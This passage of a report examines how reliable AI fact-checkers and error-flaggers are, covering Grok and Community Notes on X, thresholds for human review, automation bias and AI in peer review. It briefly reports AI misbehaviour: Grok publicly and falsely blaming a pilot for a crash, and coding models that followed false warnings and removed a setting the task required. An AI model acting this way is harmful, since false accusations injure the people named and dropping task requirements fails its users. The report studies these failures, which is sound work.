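| ChatGPT 3.5 | 20% called false, 65% unsure | none called true, 10% unsure | 40 headlines |
| GPT-5.1 with search | 9–20% not called true | 9–15% not called false | 132 headlines |
| Grok, early 2026 | 18–21% called false | 15–17% called true | Perplexity's verdicts |
| Grok and Perplexity, 2025 | not applicable | 21–28% called true | Community Notes |

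### Why verdict scales make false alarms hard to count

Some of the 21% to 28% may not be errors, because a post can be accurate and still mislead. Grok judged some posts true even though a displayed note called them misleading. Wack and Warren found that 37.4% of those notes objected to the framing, missing context, outdated information or a side detail, without disputing the central claim.

Fact-checkers use scales with labels such as "half true", which makes it unclear which labels count as flags. Grok gave a mixed verdict on 20% of the posts it answered, and Perplexity rated about 60% of those posts accurate. Grok's false discovery rate, the share of flagged posts that Perplexity rated accurate, is about 20% if only "false" counts as a flag and about 34% if mixed verdicts count too. Calling an accurate post "partly true" still accuses its author of an error, though more mildly than calling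 it "false".

It can be hard to tell which verdict an AI fact-check has given. Two people sorted 100 of Grok's replies into true, false, mixed and declined, and they disagreed on 16. They had trouble deciding whether an answer was clear or mixed. When both thought that Grok had given a clear true or false answer, they agreed on which it was 99% of the time.

One way to score a verdict is to measure how far it is from the right label. *FACT5* (Chowdhury, Fang and Muresan, 2025) did this with 150 statements from four fact-checking outlets, after converting the outlets' labels to one five-level scale from "false" to "true". It squared the distance, so calling a false statement "mostly false" scores 1 point and calling it "mostly true" scores 9. The paper's system, running on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, averaged 1.3 points, or a typical error of slightly more than one level.

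This treats near misses more fairly but doesn't show the direction of the error. Calling a true statement "half true" loses 4 points, and so does calling a half-true statement "true", although only the first is a false alarm. The score also covers only two-thirds of the test, because Chowdhury and colleagues left out the 49 statements that the system called "unverifiable" on its first attempt. Leaving them out is reasonable, since "unverifiable" has no place on the scale, but readers do react to such verdicts. In the first experiment by He and colleagues, trust in true headlines fell by 0.63 points after an "unverifiable" verdict, though in the second it rose slightly.

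Disagreement among human fact-checkers limits any score that uses their verdicts as the answer key. Suppose there are three labels, each fact-checker picks the right one with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent and fall equally on the other two labels. Two fact-checkers then agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²/2.

For this to equal the observed 59.3%, *p* must be about 75%. A model that was always right would then agree with a fact-checker only 75% of the time, and Grok-3's 57.9% agreement would mean it was right about 73% of the time. These estimates are uncertain because some posts are difficult for everyone and some have no single right label. Even so, 58% agreement doesn't mean that 42% of the verdicts were wrong.

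A model that matches human agreement rates can still be less safe than a human, because those rates count every disagreement equally. A person who chooses "half true" over "mostly true" adds as much to the count as a bot that calls a true post false. Published verdicts are also harder to match when the scale has more labels. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the models had to choose among six labels, the lowest of which is "Pants on Fire". A model that answers "false" for a "Pants on Fire" claim gets the label wrong, but hardly anyone would call that a false alarm.

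### AI-written Community Notes

Since September 2025, X has also let AI programs propose Community Notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this system, in which both people and models write notes but only people rate them. A note appears under a post only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Ordinary users therefore never see most AI notes, whereas Grok's replies are public immediately.

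Most AI notes come from X's own program, the Community Writer. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work on Community Notes, describes how it works. The program collects posts that users have questioned and estimates which ones could earn a helpful note. Two versions of Grok then research each post and either draft notes or decline. Other models reject weak drafts, for example when a note says that a photo is out of context but the cited page shows a different photo. Once a note is out for rating, the program checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if it looks likely to fail.

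X also limits how many notes an AI writer can submit each day, based on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that raters found helpful minus the share they found unhelpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. The developer of an AI writer therefore has a reason to hold back doubtful flags, unlike the people who send reports to curl.

In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown to the public, so its notes were about 1.6 times as likely as the others to be shown. Its notes received only 22% of all ratings. But only 8% to 11% of the posts from its main feeds for which it submitted a note ended up with a helpful one.

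Li and Bakker (2026) built their own AI note writer and ran it on X for three months as an independent test. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, they compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

| Outcome | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, so shown to the public | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Not helpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| No decision | 85.8% | 77.9% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |

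The AI notes appeared less often than the human notes, but raters also rejected fewer of them. They appeared less often at least partly because the AI writer had access to a post only after enough users had flagged it. As a result, on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first and had longer to collect ratings. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI notes higher on average than the human notes, though the difference was smallest on the right.

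Human raters reject few AI notes, but most never appear because the raters don't reach a decision, often for lack of ratings. A newer feature, Collaborative Notes, has the same problem. Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to volunteers' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied 19,146 versions of these notes and found that the revisions made them more helpful. The largest gains came from suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim, which implies that some drafts had serious faults. But the notes reached the public less often than those written by people or AI alone, and too few people took part.

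A helpful rating does not prove that a note is accurate. Volunteers may approve a wrong note if it is neutral in tone and cites a respectable source, much as a panel of models may accept criticism that sounds reasonable. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues that found 97% of a sample of human-written notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. That offers some reassurance about the rating system, but the result may not hold for notes written by AI.

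### The case for public verdicts and the case against

Speed is the strongest argument for bots that answer in public. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok typically replied in 59 seconds. When a post eventually got a displayed note, the note typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. By then, many of the post's eventual viewers may already have seen it. The delay matters because reposts fall by 46% once a note is attached, according to Slaughter and colleagues (cited by Miller and colleagues).

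Bots cover far more posts than Community Notes, which volunteers write on X. Of the posts that people had asked Grok about, only 3.3% carried a displayed note, and 84% had no note of any kind. Grok can also confirm that a post is true, which the other systems rarely do. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes defending these posts, but X's rules kept all of them from appearing. Professional fact-checkers rate only about 8% of the claims they publish on as true. Grok judged about half of the questioned posts true, so many people who doubt a post would benefit from having it confirmed.

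He and colleagues spent about 48 cents on searches for each participant, or 6 cents per headline for people who checked all eight, and the model itself added little to the cost. This low cost and accuracy close to that of individual fact-checkers make a good case for letting people ask a bot about posts they doubt.

One argument against showing AI fact-checks to the public is that they can fail on breaking news, when the answer matters most and the web has the least reliable information. Glauser describes how Grok wrongly blamed a transgender pilot for a helicopter crash, an error that Al Jazeera had reported. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes similar problems in a conflict where AI-generated footage and recycled videos were common. Manipulated content spread much further in the 2026 war with Iran, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the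 Age of AI* (2026). Li and Bakker found little or no advantage for AI notes on posts about AI-generated content, so the weakness does not seem limited to Grok. Indicator, a publication that tracks requests to Grok, thinks it may be right more often than wrong at scale but strongly advises against relying on it for fast-moving stories or images of conflict.

Chatbots also repeat their mistakes. He and colleagues found that the chatbots they tested gave highly consistent verdicts on the same headline, so when a chatbot is wrong, nearly everyone who asks it will get the same wrong answer. When three fact-checkers disagree, readers can at least see that the matter is open. The falsely accused pilot could not have corrected the chatbot before others read its answer.

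Grok's replies often give readers little to check. In the sample from early 2026, 30% named a source or gave a link, 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. Readers would look at a source for fewer than one answer in ten if they opened sources as rarely as in the earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite. Requiring a link and a short quotation from the source would help, though many people would still read only the verdict.

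Another danger is that a company might extend the bot from posts that people question to all posts. Judging by Grok's own verdicts, about half of the questioned posts are false, and this high base rate keeps down the share of flags that are wrong. Suppose a bot catches 80% of false posts and wrongly flags 20% of true ones. If half the posts it checks are false, 20% of its flags are wrong, but if only 5% are false, 83% are wrong. A bot can therefore be accurate enough to answer questions but not nearly accurate enough to label posts automatically. How low the error rate must be for flags that no person reviews depends on how much harm a wrong flag does.

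Public bots may also weaken the system in which people review AI fact-checks before readers see them. Indicator reports on a study by Zhou and Hou that compared activity on Community Notes with the trend before Grok's launch on X. Requests for notes, the number of contributors, new notes and ratings all fell in the three months after the launch. Renault and colleagues also found a fall in proposed notes but don't claim that Grok caused it. AI writers can replace the missing notes but not the missing raters, because X lets only people decide which notes the public sees. By September 2026, the number of helpful notes per day was 86% higher than before AI writers started.

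## When a flag deserves human review and when it can be made public

Someone who receives a flag can ignore it, check it, or act on it without checking. The best choice depends on how likely the flag is to be right and how much harm each possible mistake would do, so a flag can be worth a minute of an author's time to check but still be too unreliable to include in a public verdict.

### The review rule

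Let *p* be the chance that a flag is right, *c* the effort of checking it, *B* the benefit of fixing a real error and *H* the harm of acting on a false alarm, all in the same unit, such as minutes of work. Ignoring a flag is worth zero. Checking it always takes *c* and gains *B* if the flag is right, so checking is worth *pB* − *c* on average. Acting on a flag without checking it gains *B* if the flag is right and does harm *H* if it is wrong, so this is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* on average.

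Checking therefore beats ignoring if

*p* > *c*/*B*,

and acting unchecked beats checking if (1 − *p*)*H* < *c*, or

*p* > 1 − *c*/*H*.

*B* drops out of the second condition because both choices fix a real error. Between the two thresholds, a person should review the flag.

Suppose a check takes 10 minutes, fixing a real error is worth 60 minutes, and acting on a false alarm loses 200 minutes. The thresholds are then 17% for checking a flag and 95% for acting on it without a check. The table shows the results, in minutes per flag, for three precisions from earlier sections and for one very reliable checker.

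| Chance that the flag is right | Value of checking | Value of acting unchecked | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% (vulnerabilities in curl's November batch) | −3 | −171 | Ignore |
| 68% (ChatGPT on Wikipedia) | +31 | −23 | Review |
| 83% (Bianchi and colleagues' checker) | +40 | +16 | Review |
| 97% (invented) | +48 | +52 | Act unchecked |

These costs are invented, and both checks and missed errors cost far more at curl, so the ratios are more useful. When 11% of flags are right, checking is worthwhile if missing a real error would cost more than nine times as much as a check. That holds for a serious security hole but not for a misplaced comma. When 83% are right, acting on a flag without checking it is better only if acting on a false alarm would cost less than about six times as much as a check.

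With the same *B* and *H*, a check that takes longer than 46 minutes is never the best choice. It is then better to act on flags that are more than 77% likely to be right and ignore the rest.

Doctors use the same reasoning to decide when to order a test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer introduced. A doctor rules out the disease if its probability is below the testing threshold, treats without a test if it is above the test-treatment threshold, and orders a test in between. These thresholds account for errors in the test, whereas the rule above assumes that the reviewer is always right. Human reviewers also make mistakes, and accounting for them changes the rule's thresholds considerably.

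The rule also assumes that flags are independent. If a faulty PDF conversion causes five false alarms, a person who spots the problem can dismiss all five at once, while software that acts on them without review makes five mistakes. Five correct flags about the same error provide no more benefit than one.

When someone applies a proposed correction without checking it, *p* must be the chance that the correction is right. Bianchi and colleagues and curl's maintainers both found that this is lower than the chance that the flag is right.

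When software passes flags straight to a coding model, the model may act on mistaken ones. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes tests in which conventional code analysers sent security warnings to models that were writing programs. On one set of tasks, about half of the warnings on working programs were false alarms. On another, some warnings flagged a network setting that the task required. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although they had been told to put the task first. A human programmer would probably have ignored the warning.

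### Private drafts and public accusations

An author who can dismiss a bad flag in 2 minutes should read any flag with more than a 3% chance of being right, and apply one without review only if that chance is above 99%. Even at 11% precision, reading a flag is worth nearly 5 minutes on average. A precision too low for a volunteer maintainer can therefore be good enough for an author, who should read almost every flag and check nearly all of them before applying them.

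If a false public accusation does as much harm as the loss of 10,000 minutes, or about four weeks of full-time work, and a check takes 10 minutes, the upper threshold, above which a flag can be published without a check, is 99.9%. The benefit of exposing a real error may also be much larger, which pushes the lower threshold, below which a flag can be dropped without a check, towards zero. When both the harm and the benefit are large, nearly every flag needs human review.

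It is also very hard to show that a checker is reliable enough to use without human review. To be 95% confident that more than 95% of its flags are right, an evaluator would have to check 59 flags in a row without finding a false one. For 99.9%, they would have to check about 3,000, nearly ten times as many as Bianchi and colleagues did.

One person's review of each flag may not be enough before a public accusation either. Suppose the reviewer lets through 5% of false alarms. At a precision of 83%, the expected harm is 17% × 5% × 10,000 minutes, or 85 minutes per flag, which is more than the 60-minute benefit of a real correction. The obvious second check is to show the flag to the person accused and wait for an answer before publishing. Google's researchers did something similar with the flawed cryptography paper.

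Speed is the best argument for skipping these steps. A false post on a social network spreads while a person checks it, so *c* includes the harm from the delay. If that harm is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes, the threshold for acting without a check falls from 99.9% to about 90%. Perplexity agreed with about 80% of Grok's "false" verdicts, which is below even the lower threshold.

### Better estimates and cheaper checks

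Using one average precision for all types of flag can lead to the wrong choice for most flags. In the audit by Zubeldia and colleagues, judges found 3% of general-issue flags clearly false, against at least 30% of mathematics flags. With the costs in the table, an author could act on general-issue flags without checking them but should review mathematics flags. Models supplied the 3% figure, though, so it would be wise to check it by hand first. A group that uses a checker regularly can estimate these rates by judging a few dozen flags of each type.

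A checker can also make its flags easier to verify by supplying a quotation, a page number, a counterexample or a short program that triggers the bug. Cutting the time for a check from 10 minutes to 2 lowers the first threshold from 17% to 3%, so many doubtful flags become worth checking. It also raises the second threshold from 95% to 99%, because skipping a 2-minute check saves less time.

A verification pass helps only a little if the model just gives its opinion of each flag. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged AI feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. The models typically accepted over 96% of the correct feedback but rejected less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. A pass with those rates would raise precision from 83% to only about 86%.

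A stricter pass removes more false alarms but also loses more correct flags. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the bad feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the good. Its pass would raise the same precision to about 90% but discard one correct flag in six. Jain and colleagues got better results than a majority vote by letting any four of the 14 models veto a piece of feedback. This rejected 31% of the bad feedback, compared with 19% for the majority vote, and still kept over 95% of the good.

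These were models from 2024 and 2025, and some filtering tasks are easier. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that, at a company using conventional code checkers, the best filter separated true warnings from false ones with 93% to 94% accuracy. Most of those warnings concerned short fragments of code. The study concludes that such filters could replace at least one round of manual review when warnings go through several.

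When there are more flags than a reviewer has time to check, it is best to rank them by expected benefit per minute of checking, *pB*/*c*. A typo flag that is 95% likely to be right, takes a minute to check and is worth 2 minutes if right scores 1.9. An objection to a proof that is 40% likely to be right, takes an hour to check and is worth 600 minutes if right scores 4, so it should come first. Ranking by probability alone would put typos ahead of more valuable flags like this one.

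### Confidence and agreement as guides

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that a checker's own confidence helps somewhat in sorting out which flags to trust, but not enough to replace a check.

On the SPOT benchmark, Son and colleagues found only a weak relation between confidence and success, and most of the models reported confidence near zero. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports a better result for Google's Gemma on its own answers to questions. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, Gemma's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when asked to verify its answers, Gemma still endorsed 68% of the wrong ones.

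Cautious wording doesn't seem to help readers much either. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports that rewriting models' least confident answers to sound uncertain did not make errors easier to spot, because the models were often confident when they were wrong. A more promising use of confidence is to decide how much further checking a claim gets, as the system in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) does.

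Repeating the same check gives a stronger signal. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Claude five times each on ten small programs and compared the findings with those of their company's conventional code checker. Of the 158 distinct findings that matched the checker's, 85% appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that did not match, 14% appeared in all five runs and half appeared only once. If every unmatched finding were false, keeping only the findings that appeared in all five runs would raise precision from 50% to 86% and lose 15% of the correct findings.

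But some unmatched findings were probably right. In one program, all 25 runs reported a flaw in a database query, and Tal and colleagues think their own product had missed it. All 25 runs also reported this type of flaw in another program, where the code only prints the query and never sends it to a database. So a false alarm can appear in every run if the code looks like a well-known mistake.

Agreement between different models has the same weakness. In the earlier example of a text with 3 errors in 100 claims, the checker's precision is 29%. If a second, equally good checker makes its mistakes independently, 85% of the flags they agree on are right, but this falls to 35% if the second checker repeats half of the first one's false alarms.

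Models share many mistakes. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in mathematics tutoring sessions. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement with each other was 0.76 to 0.78, but their agreement with the human consensus was only 0.52 to 0.60. Their majority vote scored 0.57, no better than the best single model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that accounting for shared errors changed the conclusion in up to 28% of comparisons between systems. It also cites earlier work in which more capable models made more similar errors.

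Requiring several models to agree on a flag also discards real errors. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested models on 24 known faults in a benchmark. The share of faults identified exactly was 62.5% when counting those found by at least two models, but only 45.8% when counting those found by at least three. *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a real security flaw that a group of ten models missed because fewer than six of them reported it. Agreement is a sensible way to decide which flags to read first, but a flag that only one model raises may still be important.

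### Why an absence of flags clears nothing

The rule covers only the flags that a checker raises. A reader may also be tempted to trust the passages it leaves alone.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI code reviewers on 1,000 changes to open-source programs, each containing a bug that developers had confirmed. The best reviewer, running on Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6 about five months earlier. This is fast progress, but the newer model still missed more than a quarter of the bugs.

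The best reviewer was weaker on bugs that human reviewers had also missed. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before accepting the change, but only 64.2% of those that people had found later. Bugs were also harder to catch in large changes or when they depended on distant parts of the program, and results were much worse on private company code. Yang and colleagues conclude that people still need to take part in reviews.

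Research papers have the same problem. By the rough estimate in the section on expert checks, an average machine-learning paper would still contain two or three mistakes after its author fixed every one that the GPT-5 checker found. A "no errors found" badge is also a public verdict, and for an average paper it would probably be wrong.

### Tired reviewers and trusting ones

People who receive many false alarms tend to stop reading them carefully. Hospitals have studied this for years in software that warns staff about drug allergies, risky prescriptions and abnormal vital signs. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that doctors override more than 90% of alerts in some systems, and that dismissing alerts can become a habit that leads doctors to miss important ones.

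*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerting. Thirty found mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Some nurses ignored the alarms or deliberately turned them off. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who got fewer than 10. The nurses rated themselves, and wards with many alerts may differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

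A high override rate doesn't prove alert fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that staff may have good reasons to override an alert, such as a duplicate message or a known exception. If 90% of alerts are useless, staff are right to override those, but the danger is that they dismiss the other 10% as well.

Fatigue raises the lower threshold of the review rule. If a tired reviewer recognises only half of the correct flags, each check brings half the benefit, and the threshold doubles from 17% to 33%. A wrong flag takes time to check and also tires the reviewer, who is then less likely to recognise the next correct one. This is a good reason to hide flags that are barely worth checking.

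The opposite mistake is to trust the machine too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest experiment on wrong advice, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

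| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect in ordinary work, since nobody's treatment depended on the answers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared 13 studies and found that automation bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their real jobs. Five of the studies that found it used online workers with no stake in the result. An author reading flags on their own paper is more like the experts, while a conference reviewer with six unfamiliar papers and a deadline may be more like the online workers.

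The review rule can allow for this. If the reviewer accepts a share *e* of false alarms but still recognises every right flag, checking beats ignoring only if

*p* > (*c* + *eH*) / (*B* + *eH*).

If a reviewer accepts half of all false alarms, this threshold is 69% with the original costs, instead of 17%. Reviewing flags that are 68% likely to be right is then slightly worse than ignoring them. An organisation could measure *e* by slipping some known false alarms into the list.

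Two simple measures make reviewers less likely to defer to the AI. First, they could read the paper and note its problems before opening the AI's list. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that people rely less on a machine if they decide before they see its advice. Second, the AI could support its flags with evidence that is easy to check, such as a quotation the reviewer can look up, instead of a fluent paragraph of reasoning. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an answer gets harder to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

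### Four roles for AI in peer review

Jayaram and colleagues, who built Google's Paper Assistant Tool, distinguish four roles for AI in peer review, based partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. They do not give error rates for these roles. The figures in the table, except those in the third row, come from applying the review rule with illustrative costs.

| Role | Who checks the flags | Share of flags that should be right | Right of reply |
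|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool for authors | The author | More than 3% | None needed |
| 2. Tool for reviewers | The reviewer | More than 33%, or 60% with careless reviewers | Authors can challenge a point as an AI error |
| 3. Supporting reviewer | The chair who decides | About 90%, as for good human reviewers | Authors answer before any decision |
| 4. Full automation | Nobody | About 99%, or 92% with a good appeal process | Appeal to a person |

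When only a paper's authors see the flags, they remain responsible for the paper and can ignore any flag, so little harm is done even if many of the flags are wrong.

A reviewer who uses AI knows the paper less well, so checking a flag may take longer. If a check takes 20 minutes instead of 2, the threshold is 33%, or 60% if the reviewer also accepts one false flag in five. Jayaram and colleagues warn that reviewers may hide their use of AI and defend its mistakes to protect their authority. The risk is real, since Pangram's detector classed 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated, which broke the conference's rules. Jayaram and colleagues suggest letting reviewers use the tools openly and letting authors mark points as hallucinated, so that someone looks at them again.

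In the third role, the AI writes its own full review, limited to objective matters such as proofs and experimental design, and a human chair makes the decision. Few chairs have time to check every criticism, so the AI's criticisms should be correct about as often as a human reviewer's, or about 90% of the time. That target is based on the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, in which scientists judged 92% of the best human reviewer's criticisms correct. Authors also need a chance to reply before any rejection, which the first phase of AAAI's trial did not allow.

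Jayaram and colleagues add a "role 3.5", in which the AI also gives a rating or recommends acceptance. A false-alarm rate can't show whether a rating is fair, because there is often no correct rating to compare it with.

In the fourth role, flags decide the outcome without human review. Suppose a wrong rejection creates two weeks of work for the authors and a human check would take an hour. The decisive flags then have to be right about 99% of the time. Appeals can lower this threshold by reducing the harm. If they reverse 90% of wrong rejections and each appeal takes the authors five hours, the threshold falls to 92%. Jayaram and colleagues suggest starting where less is at stake, with an online archive in which authors answer AI reviewers over several rounds.

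A checker that meets its target in a test may later miss it. In their survey of AI in scientific publishing, Wang and colleagues warn that such tests can overstate an AI reviewer's reliability once authors learn to tailor their papers to it. A conference would therefore need to check a sample of flags every year.

### Human reviewers also err and disagree

Human review is also unreliable, so it may seem unfair to hold AI to these standards. In 2021, NeurIPS sent 10% of its submissions to two independent committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. At an acceptance rate of 22.7%, two committees deciding at random would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35%, so the real committees were closer to chance than to full agreement by this measure. One committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

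An AI reviewer doesn't have to be perfect. If 10% of the criticisms from a conference's human reviewers are false, an AI reviewer with the same rate is no worse in that respect, and it may find errors that people miss. A fair comparison would have the same experts judge human and AI reviews of the same papers.

But the NeurIPS figure measures disagreement, and much of that disagreement concerned borderline papers. The figure falls to 16% when those papers are excluded. Reviewers can disagree about whether a result is important without either making a factual mistake. A model that always gives the same answer would have a disagreement rate of 0% even if that answer were always wrong.

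Disagreement between people also has an advantage, because a sound paper that one conference rejects may be accepted by another. If two conferences each wrongly reject 30% of sound papers, and their mistakes are independent, only 9% of sound papers are rejected by both. If both use the same AI reviewer and it repeats its mistakes, both reject the same 30%. Jayaram and colleagues raise the related concern that centralised AI reviewers could reduce the diversity of opinion in a field. A conference that gives AI a deciding role should therefore use a different system from other conferences, or send appeals to people who have not seen the AI's verdict.
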